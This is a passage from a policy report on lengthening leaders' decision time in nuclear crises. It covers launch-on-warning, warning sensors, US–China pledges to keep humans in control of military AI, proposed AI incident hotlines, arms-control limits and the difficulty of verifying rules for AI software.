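Leaders gain time if warning arrives earlier or if they can safely decide later. A government can do a lot about both on its own, but restraining a rival's AI or weapons requires the rival's agreement and usually a way to verify compliance.

### What a government can do alone

The most direct change is to stop planning to launch on warning. A president willing to lose the silo missiles could let the minute-17 deadline in Blair's timeline pass and wait to see whether anything exploded. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

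Outsiders could not verify such a change, because it would alter only plans and training, not the missiles or silos. But much of the benefit would remain even if Moscow did not believe the change was real, because a president who intends to wait is less likely to start a war over a false alarm.

Storing warheads away from their missiles would be easier to check, since inspectors could confirm that a missile carried none. It would also make a launch within half an hour impossible. But in a crisis, each side would want to put its warheads back before the other did, and either might mistake the other's work for preparation to attack.

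Critics of waiting argue that a country could lose its missiles, its command system or both. Its remaining force would depend on what it keeps outside its silos. Suppose two countries each have 400 warheads in silos, but one has another 600 on submarines at sea and the other has only 20. If both wait and lose every silo, the first can still retaliate with 600 warheads and the second with 20. The United States is closer to the first country and China to the second.

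Losing command could be worse, because warheads at sea cannot be used to retaliate if no order reaches them. A government that plans to wait therefore needs command posts, radio links and successors that would survive the attack. Pre-delegation, which authorises officers in advance to launch, costs less and avoids a rushed decision by the president, but an officer could launch by mistake.

In an earlier example, planning to launch on warning carried a 0.5 per cent risk each year of a mistaken nuclear attack. Giving up launch on warning would remove that risk. If all nuclear wars are equally bad, the change is worth making unless it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by at least 0.5 percentage points. Such an increase seems unlikely for a country with hundreds of warheads hidden at sea, but it is harder to rule out for a country without them.

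Some analysts would respond to short warning by speeding up decisions rather than giving leaders more time. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence scholars with the US Air Force, doubt that states could agree to limit hypersonic weapons. According to Chyba, they suggest that the United States may need an AI system with responses chosen in advance, one that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to keep up. This would protect the missiles by leaving the president no time to decide. Chyba objects that such a system, reacting to new Russian weapons, would be very prone to accidents that develop too fast for people to stop.

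Relying more on submarines would make waiting less risky. Rivals can count submarines in port and watch shipyards build new ones, so they would have a fair idea of the fleet's size. But China could not do this quickly, because its submarines are few and probably noisy. Submarine missiles also leave the other side less time to decide. Chyba cites the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin's figure of a 14-minute flight time for an American submarine warhead fired from 4,000 km away, about half that of an intercontinental missile. Two navies could agree to patrol further from each other's coasts, but neither could check this without finding submarines the other wants to keep hidden.

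Separating nuclear from conventional command would deal with entanglement. If a government kept some satellites and radio links for nuclear forces only, and told its rivals which ones, an enemy fighting a conventional war could leave them alone. But the enemy would have to trust the government about where a satellite's data went, and the list would help anyone planning a nuclear attack. Separation would also weaken conventional forces. If American warning satellites no longer alerted the interceptors on Guam, the base there would be easier to hit.

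Adding sensors is the least controversial of these changes. Chyba points out that quickly replacing a lost warning satellite does little to help in a crisis unless the replacement is working within the half hour that an attack takes. It would be better to spread the job over many satellites, protect them and add decoys. The Pentagon is also looking at software to combine the data. According to Agahi, its Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would find connections analysts might miss between satellite, radar and other intelligence.

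More satellites could still alarm a rival, because a large constellation that photographs the ground might follow mobile launchers as well as watch for attacks. China would have to guess which purpose mattered to the United States. Chyba suggests that states could agree not to build constellations capable of tracking each other's mobile missiles. Anyone with good telescopes and radars can check how many satellites a country has and where they orbit. Under such an agreement, the United States would have to give up some hope of destroying Chinese missiles before launch, and the government would have to defend that choice to Congress.

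### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists Britain, France, China and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have said they will not build AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems. The resolution is not binding, and several nuclear-armed countries, including the United States, voted against it.

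Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meetings in September and November 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of what they agreed at the September meeting in Washington. The list includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, but no pledge about human control. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called the AI talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November.

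The stronger promise was verbal. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Where the agreement appears |
|---|---|---|
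| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | China's written list and a White House announcement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, November 2026 | A dialogue on nuclear risks | A joint written declaration |

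Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The broader version would forbid an orbiting interceptor from firing at a rising missile without human approval, which Golden Dome may need to do, while the narrower version might allow it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A more detailed agreement may be some way off, since at the time of the summit Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

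Even a clear written pledge to keep a human in control would not give a president more time. The president in Blair's timeline is already in control and has seven minutes to decide. A leader could approve a machine's recommendation after ten seconds and still keep the pledge. The pledge would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's solution, which cuts the leader's decision time to zero, but it would not set a minimum time.

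Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed what it means. Leaders might make the final decision but choose from options drawn up by software. Kimball therefore suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading towards nuclear escalation. For example, if a program detected an intruder, a block might prevent it from striking back at a Chinese military network until a person approved. That would gain some time, but it would also slow the response to a real attack. As in the earlier example of two armed forces tempted to drop their checks, each side would have a reason to remove its own firebreaks and hope that the other kept them.

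### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific proposals in September 2026. Jiang also wrote the critique of American military AI with Ding Yi. Sisson and Jiang both take part in a US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command. Either rule would remove one source of sudden alarm, an attack that no one had ordered, but the victim of an attack still could not tell whether a person had approved it.

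Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. One government might mean that an officer examines each target, and the other that an officer switched the system on hours earlier. A shared definition would also make it harder to judge AI in American and Chinese command systems by different standards, as Ding and Jiang's article did.

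Jiang's remaining proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's automated defence appeared to attack the other's network, the first country's government could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. AsiaOne reported in mid-September that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

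In January, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University gave reasons to doubt that Beijing would answer a call on the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Junior officers have little freedom to speak for themselves, and agreeing on a response at the top "may take days if not longer". A hotline this slow could help investigate a strange cyberattack, but it would not help during a missile alarm.

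Leaders could get around this by approving some messages in advance. According to the Kremlin, Russia's notice before the first Oreshnik launch went out automatically, so leaders did not have to meet to write it. Similarly, a duty officer in Beijing could have standing orders to report a malfunctioning system. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe the report, since a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message.

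### Limits and notices for weapons

Chyba thinks limits on some hypersonic weapons are technically possible, because countries have to test these missiles and their rivals can watch the tests. The obstacles are mostly political. Several states want non-nuclear versions, and a treaty would probably have to include countries besides the United States and Russia.

A ban on gliders would also save less time than its supporters might hope, because a ballistic missile on a low path can arrive just as soon. Unless the treaty also restricted those paths, an attacker could switch to such missiles without losing speed. A ban on testing missiles this way would be fairly easy to monitor, because satellites and radars can follow a test flight. The better argument for limiting gliders is that defenders cannot tell where they are going.

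Launch notices address that uncertainty more cheaply. A country tells its rival in advance when and where it will fire a missile, so that officers who see the launch have an explanation for it. A new agreement could include gliders and missiles of the Oreshnik's range, which the Kremlin says existing agreements don't cover. It would work best for tests, because few attackers would announce a wartime strike in advance. A country planning a surprise nuclear attack could also disguise it by giving notice of a test.

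Limits on missile defence have a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to a few defended sites until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each country could monitor the other's sites by satellite. A modern version could cap the number of interceptors in orbit. At CBO's ratio of 7,800 in orbit for every 20 within range, a cap of 1,560 would leave about four in range. That would be enough to fire two at each of two North Korean missiles, but of little use against even a weakened Chinese force. The cap would also mean abandoning Trump's order for a defence against China and Russia.

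Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The treaty also covered Russia's Avangard glider, because it rides on an intercontinental missile, and Russian officers showed the glider to American inspectors in 2019.

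New START's data exchanges and inspections helped leaders, although they did not lengthen missile flight times and had broken down before the treaty expired. Chyba argues that such openness makes crises safer by reassuring each side that the other has no secret advantage. Leaders who know roughly what weapons their rival has are less likely to begin a crisis expecting an attack. In the false-alarm example, that expectation mattered about as much as a second sensor.

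Talks on a replacement have barely begun. In a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Croucher notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

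In one small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's long-standing condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On the morning of the summit, though, Trump told Fox News that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for an end to China's build-up, and called that "a hard thing to do". China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

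### Why software is harder to check than a launcher

Missile launchers are large and take months to build. Other countries can count them by satellite and send inspectors to bases to confirm the number. A country that wanted to break a limit of 100 launchers would need factories, crews and somewhere to hide the extra ones.

Inspectors have nothing comparable to check in software. Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every attack on a command network. The difference between a program that requires this approval and one that doesn't might be a single setting. Even if inspectors read the whole program, its owner could later change the setting or run a different copy elsewhere. The owner would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, because anyone who read the code might find a way to attack it. Chyba finds it hard to imagine any plausible inspection system for AI, since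 the technology is so widespread and its military uses are often secret.

Governments could build some safeguards into hardware instead. If a launch order required two officers to turn keys that were not connected to any computer, inspectors could examine the keys without reading any code. This would be little help against cyberattacks, which can be launched without a mechanical step.

Rules about behaviour avoid part of the problem. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. For example, they could also use it to agree how far an uncrewed boat must stay from a missile submarine's escort. The escort's crew could measure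 the distance themselves, whatever software was steering the boat.
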